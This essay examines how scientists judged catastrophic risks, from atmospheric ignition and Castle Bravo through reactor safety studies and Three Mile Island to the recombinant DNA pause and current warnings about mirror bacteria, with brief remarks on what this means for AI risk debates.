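In the summer of 1942, the physicists planning the first atomic bomb had to judge whether it might destroy all life on Earth. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller warned that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could ignite more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who became head of the project's theorists, thought this very unlikely, but Robert Oppenheimer still traveled to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a specialist in how hot gases lose energy as light. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. When the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen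 nuclei fuse. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, an official watching the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Teller wrote up the argument a year later with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, in a secret report for the Los Alamos laboratory. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can break up into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). These fast nuclei collide with other nuclei and with electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to the X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The reaction can spread only if each burning region keeps enough heat to ignite the next, and burning nitrogen would lose its heat too fast.

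Where they had no measurements, the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they touch. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. To ignite the air, a bomb would have to heat a ball of it more than 50 meters in radius to roughly that temperature. This would take the complete fission of over a thousand tons of material, while the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

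The report is less confident at the end than at the beginning. Teller and his colleagues could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to do that work, though for security reasons nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb without igniting the atmosphere. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated in 1979 that igniting the ocean would take a 20-million-megaton bomb, even if the water contained twenty times its actual share of deuterium (heavy hydrogen).

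A second argument for safety needed far fewer numbers. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, Bethe pointed out that the air around an atomic bomb is much cooler than the center of an ordinary star, which he put at about 20 million degrees. Stars contain the same kinds of nuclei and burn them slowly, so the air should react even less.

Neither argument produced a probability. According to a popular story, the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the test would destroy the world. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have given such a figure. The physicists had a good explanation of why the fire wouldn't spread, but they had some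 doubt about whether the explanation was complete and no way to turn that doubt into a probability.

### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a much worse prediction eight years after the ignition report. On March 1, 1954, its scientists detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, they expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15.

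The error came from the fuel. It was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium, and 40 percent of its lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Lithium-6 turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and tritium fuses very readily with deuterium. The designers assumed the rest of the lithium, nearly all lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7, which also produced tritium, as The National Interest explains in *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Public anger about the fallout contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

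Each calculation left out a nuclear reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ignored the neutrons from a bomb, which turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Wiescher and Langanke note that bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air by the 1960s. Ignoring the neutrons didn't affect the conclusion about ignition, but the yield estimate was badly wrong because it left out the lithium-7 reaction.

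The ignition argument was also better protected against mistakes. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of about 2.5, could have overturned the ratio of 1.6, but it would hardly have affected the other half of the argument, that the Trinity bomb was more than a hundred thousand times too small to heat the air sufficiently. The Bravo designers were making a best estimate of the yield and had no such margin. With that much room for error, people can sometimes predict much more reliably that something won't happen than how large an effect will be.

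### How much a safety argument can prove

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, worried in 1946 that the first underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but warned that even the best human intellect "has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen far into new territory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of worry into arithmetic. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

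P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is right contributes 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. An independent check of the argument could therefore help a lot, whereas adding decimal places to the original calculation would be useless.

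The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedicine, which suggests that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin relied on an inadequate theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists didn't yet know about radioactive heating. The model for Castle Bravo failed because the bomb's designers left out a reaction, although the underlying physics was well understood. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

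Their main case is the particle colliders, where the question was whether collisions could destroy the Earth. One analysis for the Brookhaven collider put an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year on one such risk, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody would be here to observe that record if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was true even though the argument for it was flawed.

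The least certain number in the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Nobody knows how to measure it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. If it were one in a million in the example above instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only 2 in a billion. A number that is close to a guess can therefore change the total by a factor of 500. The formula is best used as a limit on what a single argument can establish. Anyone claiming a risk of one in a billion has to explain why the argument is unlikely to be wrong, and why disaster would still be unlikely if it were.

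A second, independent argument greatly reduces the added risk. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both fail one time in a million. Multiplying by the original one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster gives an added risk of one in a billion. Bethe's comparison with stars played a similar role for atmospheric ignition. But arguments by people with the same training often share assumptions, and then a mistake in one is likely to be in the other too. The same problem turned out to be central to reactor safety, because pumps meant to back each other up could fail from a shared cause.

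### How the Reactor Safety Study calculated a meltdown

Early estimates of the probability of reactor accidents differed by many orders of magnitude. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). The commission called the probability of such an accident exceedingly low but admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly. In the 1960s, one contractor estimated that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation, while a second study put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric put the chance of an accident in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion. An adviser to the commission called this "nonsense", and other experts put the chance between one in 100 and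 one in 10,000.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to produce a better estimate. About 60 people worked on the study for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which replaced the older agency in 1975, published it that year as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, and used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with one of those systems failing and traces the failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it, for which engineers have data. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that accident. Adding the probabilities of all the branches that end in melted fuel gives the probability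 of a meltdown.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and either of two emergency pumps can then keep the fuel cool. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, both fail one time in 10,000, so the fuel melts once in 10 million reactor-years. The great attraction of this method is that it can estimate how often reactors will melt down before anyone has seen it happen.

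Now suppose that one in ten of the first pump's failures has a cause that also disables the second pump, such as a fire in a shared cable duct. Both pumps then fail about once in 900 attempts, and the fuel melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years, eleven times as often. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single cause a common-cause failure. One happened at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. The core survived because the operators improvised another way to cool it.

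Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, while commissioners had expected something like one in a million. Surprisingly, the main contributors to this risk were small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures, rather than the sudden rupture of a large pipe or vessel that regulators had designed against. The team expected the typical meltdown to kill nobody, and estimated that people near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

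There was too little operating experience at the time to confirm or refute this. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, but there would have been a 5 percent chance of that even if the true rate were as high as one meltdown per 67 reactor-years. The team admitted that it couldn't prove it had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed an important one.

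### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but criticized most of how the team had applied it. They couldn't tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, because the team had handled common-cause failures poorly, which made reactors look safer than they were, but had also given operators no credit for improvising as they did at Browns Ferry, which made reactors look more dangerous. The reviewers were sure only that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an edition of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and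 that there was no way to measure whether they were.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still wanted its staff to use the method more widely, mainly to compare designs and rank hazards. The industry disagreed about the number, and in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* the contractor Science Applications, Inc. argued that the study's team had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12.

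Ten weeks after the commission's statement, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Kessler and Veser, in *The Severe Reactor Accidents of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*, trace the accident to trouble in the pipes that feed water to the steam generators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck, letting cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

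The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error. Rasmussen's team had correctly identified this kind of accident as a main source of risk, whether or not its probability estimate was sound. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident restored the reputation of the team's study and that official inquiries called for more risk assessment.

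Identifying the hazard had not been enough to control it. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling before someone noticed the valve. The reactor was at low power and survived. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

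Fukushima followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the plant, then a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Rasmussen's team had concluded that earthquakes and floods added little to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach nearly 16 meters, but the plant's defenses were still designed for a wave of about 6 meters. The company had predicted the hazard and its size quite well, but didn't act because it doubted that such a large tsunami was likely.

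### Disputes over what to count

People who have checked the estimate of one in 20,000 against the operating record get very different results, mostly because they disagree about what to count. The industry's World Nuclear Association, in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, counts three significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The physicist M. V. Ramana, whom the campaign group WISE International quotes in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, counts five commercial reactors in about 15,000 reactor-years, because he counts the three that melted at Fukushima separately. A count of core damage that includes lesser-known accidents reaches eight over a similar period.

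The last column of the table gives the chance of at least that many events if the true rate were one in 20,000 and every event were independent.

| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance if the estimate is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US commercial reactors only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accident sites worldwide (World Nuclear Association) | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
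| Commercial reactors worldwide (Ramana, in WISE International) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Broader count of core damage | 8 | 15,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 800,000 |

Every count gives a rate between 3 and 11 times higher than the estimate, but the strength of the evidence ranges from negligible to overwhelming. Counting Fukushima as three events overstates the evidence, because a single wave caused all three meltdowns, but counting it as one hides the risk that a shared cause can destroy several reactors together, which the fault trees had trouble with. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, so Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a very different design, arguably doesn't test its work. Visualizing Energy, in *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, adds that many core-damage events happened early on, often at experimental reactors.

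The study looks better once its stated uncertainty is included. Rasmussen's team said its probabilities could be off by roughly a factor of five either way, so the true rate could have been as high as one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, five meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years would be unremarkable. The old assumption of one in a million fits far worse, because it implies a chance of about one in 750,000 of seeing three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. The team's estimate was probably several times too low, but it corrected a much larger error.

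Later assessments give much lower figures, which face stronger objections. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses with very high confidence. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), almost all studies of historical accidents have found that risk assessments dramatically underestimate the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that the assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than experience shows. Assessments of Japanese plants since Fukushima put the risk of core damage between one in 100,000 and one in a million, well below the figures for comparable plants abroad.

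Defenders reply that the average since the 1950s is a poor guide to a reactor running today. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, counts near misses as well as meltdowns. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years contain 20 near misses, each with one chance in 1,000 of ending in core damage. The expected number of core-damage accidents is then 0.02, or one in 50,000 reactor-years, even if none occurred. With this approach, Wheatley and colleagues find major improvements at Western plants since Three Mile Island, and recent rates similar to those in current risk assessments. Spencer Wheatley and Didier Sornette also worked on *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, so this isn't simply the industry's view. However, the probability that a near miss ends in core damage has to come from the same kind of model that the near misses are supposed to test.

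The newest reactor designs could settle part of the dispute, but only if one melts down. Westinghouse claims about one core melt per 2 million reactor-years for its AP1000. At that rate, a hundred of these reactors running for 40 years would have only a 0.2 percent chance of a meltdown, so a single meltdown would be strong evidence against the claim. Forty years without one couldn't confirm it, because reactors a hundred times more dangerous would still have a more than 80 percent chance of avoiding a meltdown over the same period.

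### Normal accidents and high reliability

Some sociologists have disputed whether better engineering and management can prevent such accidents at all. Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island for the presidential commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that they are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to work out what is happening. When a system has both properties, he thought, several failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, even if each one is trivial. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be very rare.

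Perrow thought that adding safety devices can make a system less safe, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Organizations also face conflicting demands, because complexity requires people on the spot to think for themselves, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders at once. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but he was content to keep and improve aviation.

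A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin asked instead why some dangerous organizations fail so seldom. They spent long periods with aircraft carrier crews, air traffic controllers and the operators of a nuclear plant. On a carrier, they saw that rank mattered less at the busiest moments, when authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Crew members checked one another's work, trained constantly and earned praise for reporting their own mistakes. The researchers called such places high-reliability organizations. They had found people controlling complex, tightly coupled systems day after day, though they didn't claim that any organization could be perfect.

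Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had been no accidental nuclear war, as the Berkeley group might have expected, but the archives contained many alarming near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at a bear on the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off. Sagan mostly sided with Perrow, and he also found that the military often failed to learn from such incidents because people had reasons to hide or minimize them.

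The history of reactor accidents fits neither theory perfectly. Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case, yet an earlier incident at Davis-Besse had already shown how the accident could happen, and a warning to operators might well have prevented it. Fukushima resulted from one large wave and a company that had put off preparing for it, not from a strange interaction of small failures. Within a year of Three Mile Island, the American industry set up a body to inspect plants and share lessons, and no American power reactor has melted down since. That supports the high-reliability researchers, although at a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the most likely outcome was no meltdown anyway. Perrow's theory is harder to test because it gives no accident rate, so a long period without an accident doesn't contradict it.

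### What progress advocates and existential-risk researchers take from the record

Progress advocates care more about how much harm reactor accidents have done than about the errors in the predicted probabilities. Reactors melted more often than expected, but all of these accidents together killed far fewer people than air pollution from coal plants, which supplied much of the electricity that nuclear power could have. Jack Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), which Crawford reviewed at length, blames the industry for promising that accidents would practically never happen. Devanney wants the industry to admit that they will happen, limit the damage and compensate the people affected. On this view, regulators who demanded ever lower probabilities were asking for something nobody could measure. Devanney's approach needs only a rough estimate of the probability, and it is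 close to Wildavsky's case for resilience.

Existential-risk researchers can accept nearly all of this and still object to applying it to extinction. Engineers improved their estimates because reactors kept running and people survived the meltdowns. Igniting the atmosphere would have left no one to correct the estimate, so the physicists had to be right the first time. They were right, helped by a very wide safety margin. The usual reply to anyone who finds this reassuring is the Castle Bravo test, in which experts working on a dangerous device in a mature science failed to account for more than half of the lithium in the fuel.

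The chance that an argument is flawed matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues point out that it makes little difference when the starting estimate is moderately high, say 10 percent. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. The dispute about AI is therefore less about hidden flaws in a reassuring calculation than about the lack of a calculation both sides accept. No one has built a fault tree for an AI disaster from measured failure rates. Near misses might eventually supply some of the data, as they have for reactors, but only if people can agree on how close each one came to a catastrophe.

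## Recombinant DNA, and the decision to pause before any harm was seen

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different species. The technique had not harmed anyone, and nobody could say how likely it was to do so. Reactor engineers could at least count failed pumps and valves, but biologists had no comparable data. Some leading researchers nevertheless asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and their colleagues did so for a while.

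The technique was fairly simple. Researchers cut out a piece of DNA with an enzyme, spliced it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which made vast numbers of copies as it divided. By 1974 they had done this with DNA from frogs and fruit flies. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give *E. coli* genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of his colleagues feared that such bacteria might eventually cause cancer in people who carried them, and Berg canceled the experiment.

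### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explained in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to *Science*, that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. New DNA might therefore spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects. Berg and his ten co-signers asked scientists to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that replicates in bacteria. They had no estimate of the probability of harm, and admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might mean losing some worthwhile research.

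The halt was to last only until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. People now often cite the meeting as a model of scientific self-government, but the historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes's article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says the participants didn't start working on guidelines until lawyers there raised liability.

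They agreed that most of the work should resume, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and sorted experiments into four levels.

| Guessed risk | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
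| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Safer bacteria as they become available |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure kept below that outside | Bacteria and plasmids that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
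| High | Making a dangerous human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids that grow only in the laboratory |

They put off a few experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Biological containment was the most original part of the scheme, and it required researchers to predict very little. If a bacterium dies outside the laboratory, its new gene probably won't spread, whatever that gene does. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent about a year building such a strain. It couldn't make its cell wall without a chemical that researchers had to supply, and bile salts killed it.

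### The US guidelines and the experiments that tested the fear

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, made a stricter version of the scheme a condition of its grants in June 1976. The middle of its three levels of biological containment required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to perpetuate the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. A milliliter of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so spilling one would release up to about ten such cells. A ten-liter spill would release up to about 100,000, which is one reason to treat large cultures separately.

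NIH loosened the rules considerably in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments that used K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, partly because researchers had found the strain surprisingly weak. Two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, reported in 1975 that when volunteers swallowed billions of K-12 bacteria, the strain disappeared from their intestines within days. Smith also gave K-12 genes that help other strains cause disease, and it remained harmless. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

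Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led the most direct test of the fear about tumor viruses. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumors in newborn rodents, because a tiny dose infects a mouse and leaves antibodies in its blood. Working under maximum containment, their team inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and grew these in a weakened strain of K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and later checked the animals' blood for antibodies.

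In results published in 1979, the bacteria infected none of the mice. The purified plasmid DNA could infect mice only after the researchers used an enzyme to cut the viral DNA free. In a second set of experiments, they inserted two copies of the viral DNA, end to end, into a virus that attacks bacteria. Injections of this material infected some mice, probably because the animals' cells could recover one complete copy, but it was many orders of magnitude less infectious than polyoma itself. In newborn hamsters, live bacteria carrying the viral DNA caused no tumors, although some of the purified DNA did.

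Most biologists found the results reassuring, but Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature* the same year because the injections had shown that viral DNA could sometimes cause an infection by a new route. The experiments also tested only one virus in one weak bacterial strain, so they couldn't rule out harm from a hardier bacterium, or from one that made a toxin or hormone in the gut. They couldn't rule out rare events either, since finding no infections in 100 mice would still be consistent with a true infection rate of up to about 3 percent.

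### Whether the pause was worth it

The pause before Asilomar gave researchers time to agree on barriers, but it produced little of the knowledge that its admirers credit it with. It was short, with only seven months between the letter and the meeting, and most of molecular biology continued throughout. The Falmouth meeting and the polyoma studies came after research had resumed. Because the polyoma experiments involved a tumor virus, the rules confined them to the few laboratories with the strictest containment. Researchers learned by working cautiously behind the agreed barriers, and NIH relaxed the rules as the results came in.

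James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it and spent years attacking the regulations as a costly response to an imaginary danger. Restrictions did disrupt research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. Two years later, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to go to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment. A sample was contaminated, and the team copied the rat insulin gene instead. In the blog post *Mirror Life*, Turner (2025) summarizes an essay in which Alexander Titus describes recombinant DNA as the start of a pattern where people imagine a disaster and demand a ban, but only the benefits arrive.

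The later record supports Watson's view of the size of the danger. Thousands of laboratories now join genes across species with few of the original precautions, and nobody has traced an epidemic or an outbreak of cancer to this work. That doesn't make the 1974 decision a mistake, because nobody had this record at the time. Most of the burden on researchers came from the guidelines rather than the pause, so Watson and the admirers of Asilomar are partly judging different things. It might be fair to conclude that the pause did little harm, but that NIH took a year or two too long to loosen the rules.

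Others doubt that such a pause could be repeated. In 1974 only "several groups", in the letter's words, were planning these experiments, and most depended on public grants. Genentech, the first big company in the field, wasn't founded until 1976. A pause is harder to keep when rivals are competing for a market, and AI companies that have promised to pause may face this problem. The steps were also easy to reverse, since scientists could do a postponed experiment later and any K-12 bacteria that escaped would probably have died out on their own. These conditions explain much of why the pause held, although researchers mostly kept following the rules after the field had grown, because NIH could withdraw their funding.

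### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended the idea to the US National Science Foundation as an exciting goal. One participant told Ornes that there was no immunologist in the room. The foundation then awarded two grants for work toward mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million in total according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

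The alarm came partly from existential-risk researchers. In the same year Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder associated with effective altruism, began supporting the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research on biosecurity, including mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman couldn't find an error, so he asked ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't find one either. The group that formed around them included Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the original grants.

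In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through the gut and small wounds, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might keep growing instead, since *E. coli* and many other bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

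They also argue that the Asilomar remedies would fail. Bacteria that depend on a laboratory nutrient might evolve to survive without it, and anyone who obtained such a strain could fairly easily engineer out the dependence. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people or crops, but nobody could treat every ecosystem on Earth. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They would also prohibit certain precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, and consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. They want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

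The response has been quick for a danger that is at least a decade away. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent mirror life, according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have said they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for clear red lines and perhaps a dedicated global forum. So far, though, international bodies have mostly produced advice that nobody has to follow. In November 2026, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* was still explaining the basic facts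 to officials, and it estimated that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

### Objections to the warning

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, thinks critics of this research are warning about something far beyond current science. His group needed almost four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has also been working on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins, and it is still years from finishing. Nobody has even assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from its separate parts. Zhu (2025) proposes using that achievement as a checkpoint, since there would still be time afterward to regulate work on a mirror cell, which would be much harder to make.

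Zhu compares restrictions now to a ban on copying genes long before anyone had used the technique to make insulin. The example is awkward because scientists did halt some of that work in 1974, and recombinant insulin still reached American patients in 1982. The comparison is a stronger argument against an indefinite ban on precursors. Zhu's checkpoint is also weak because it relies on a forecast of timing. If chemists have already made the mirror parts by the time somebody assembles an ordinary cell, Adamala and colleagues expect the same method to work for a mirror one. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, which Zhu wants to build because it could speed up drug discovery.

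Other critics question how much harm mirror bacteria would do. Some of the sugars on a mirror bacterium's surface might still alert the immune system, because natural sugars vary more in handedness than proteins do. A British roundtable, reported in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), noted that reversed molecules could make a bacterium harder to detect but also less able to cause disease, and that nobody knows which effect would be larger. It added that some existing antibiotics could treat an infection. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. But at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

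### How mirror life differs from the 1975 case

The mirror-life warning is more detailed than the one from Berg and his co-signers, who could say little about how a spliced gene would cause an epidemic. It describes a chain of causes, and one or two of the links are nearly certain. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author of the warning, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria. It is much less certain that they could grow inside a host or compete in the wild. If four independent links each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 24 percent chance, and at 30 percent each it would have less than 1 percent.

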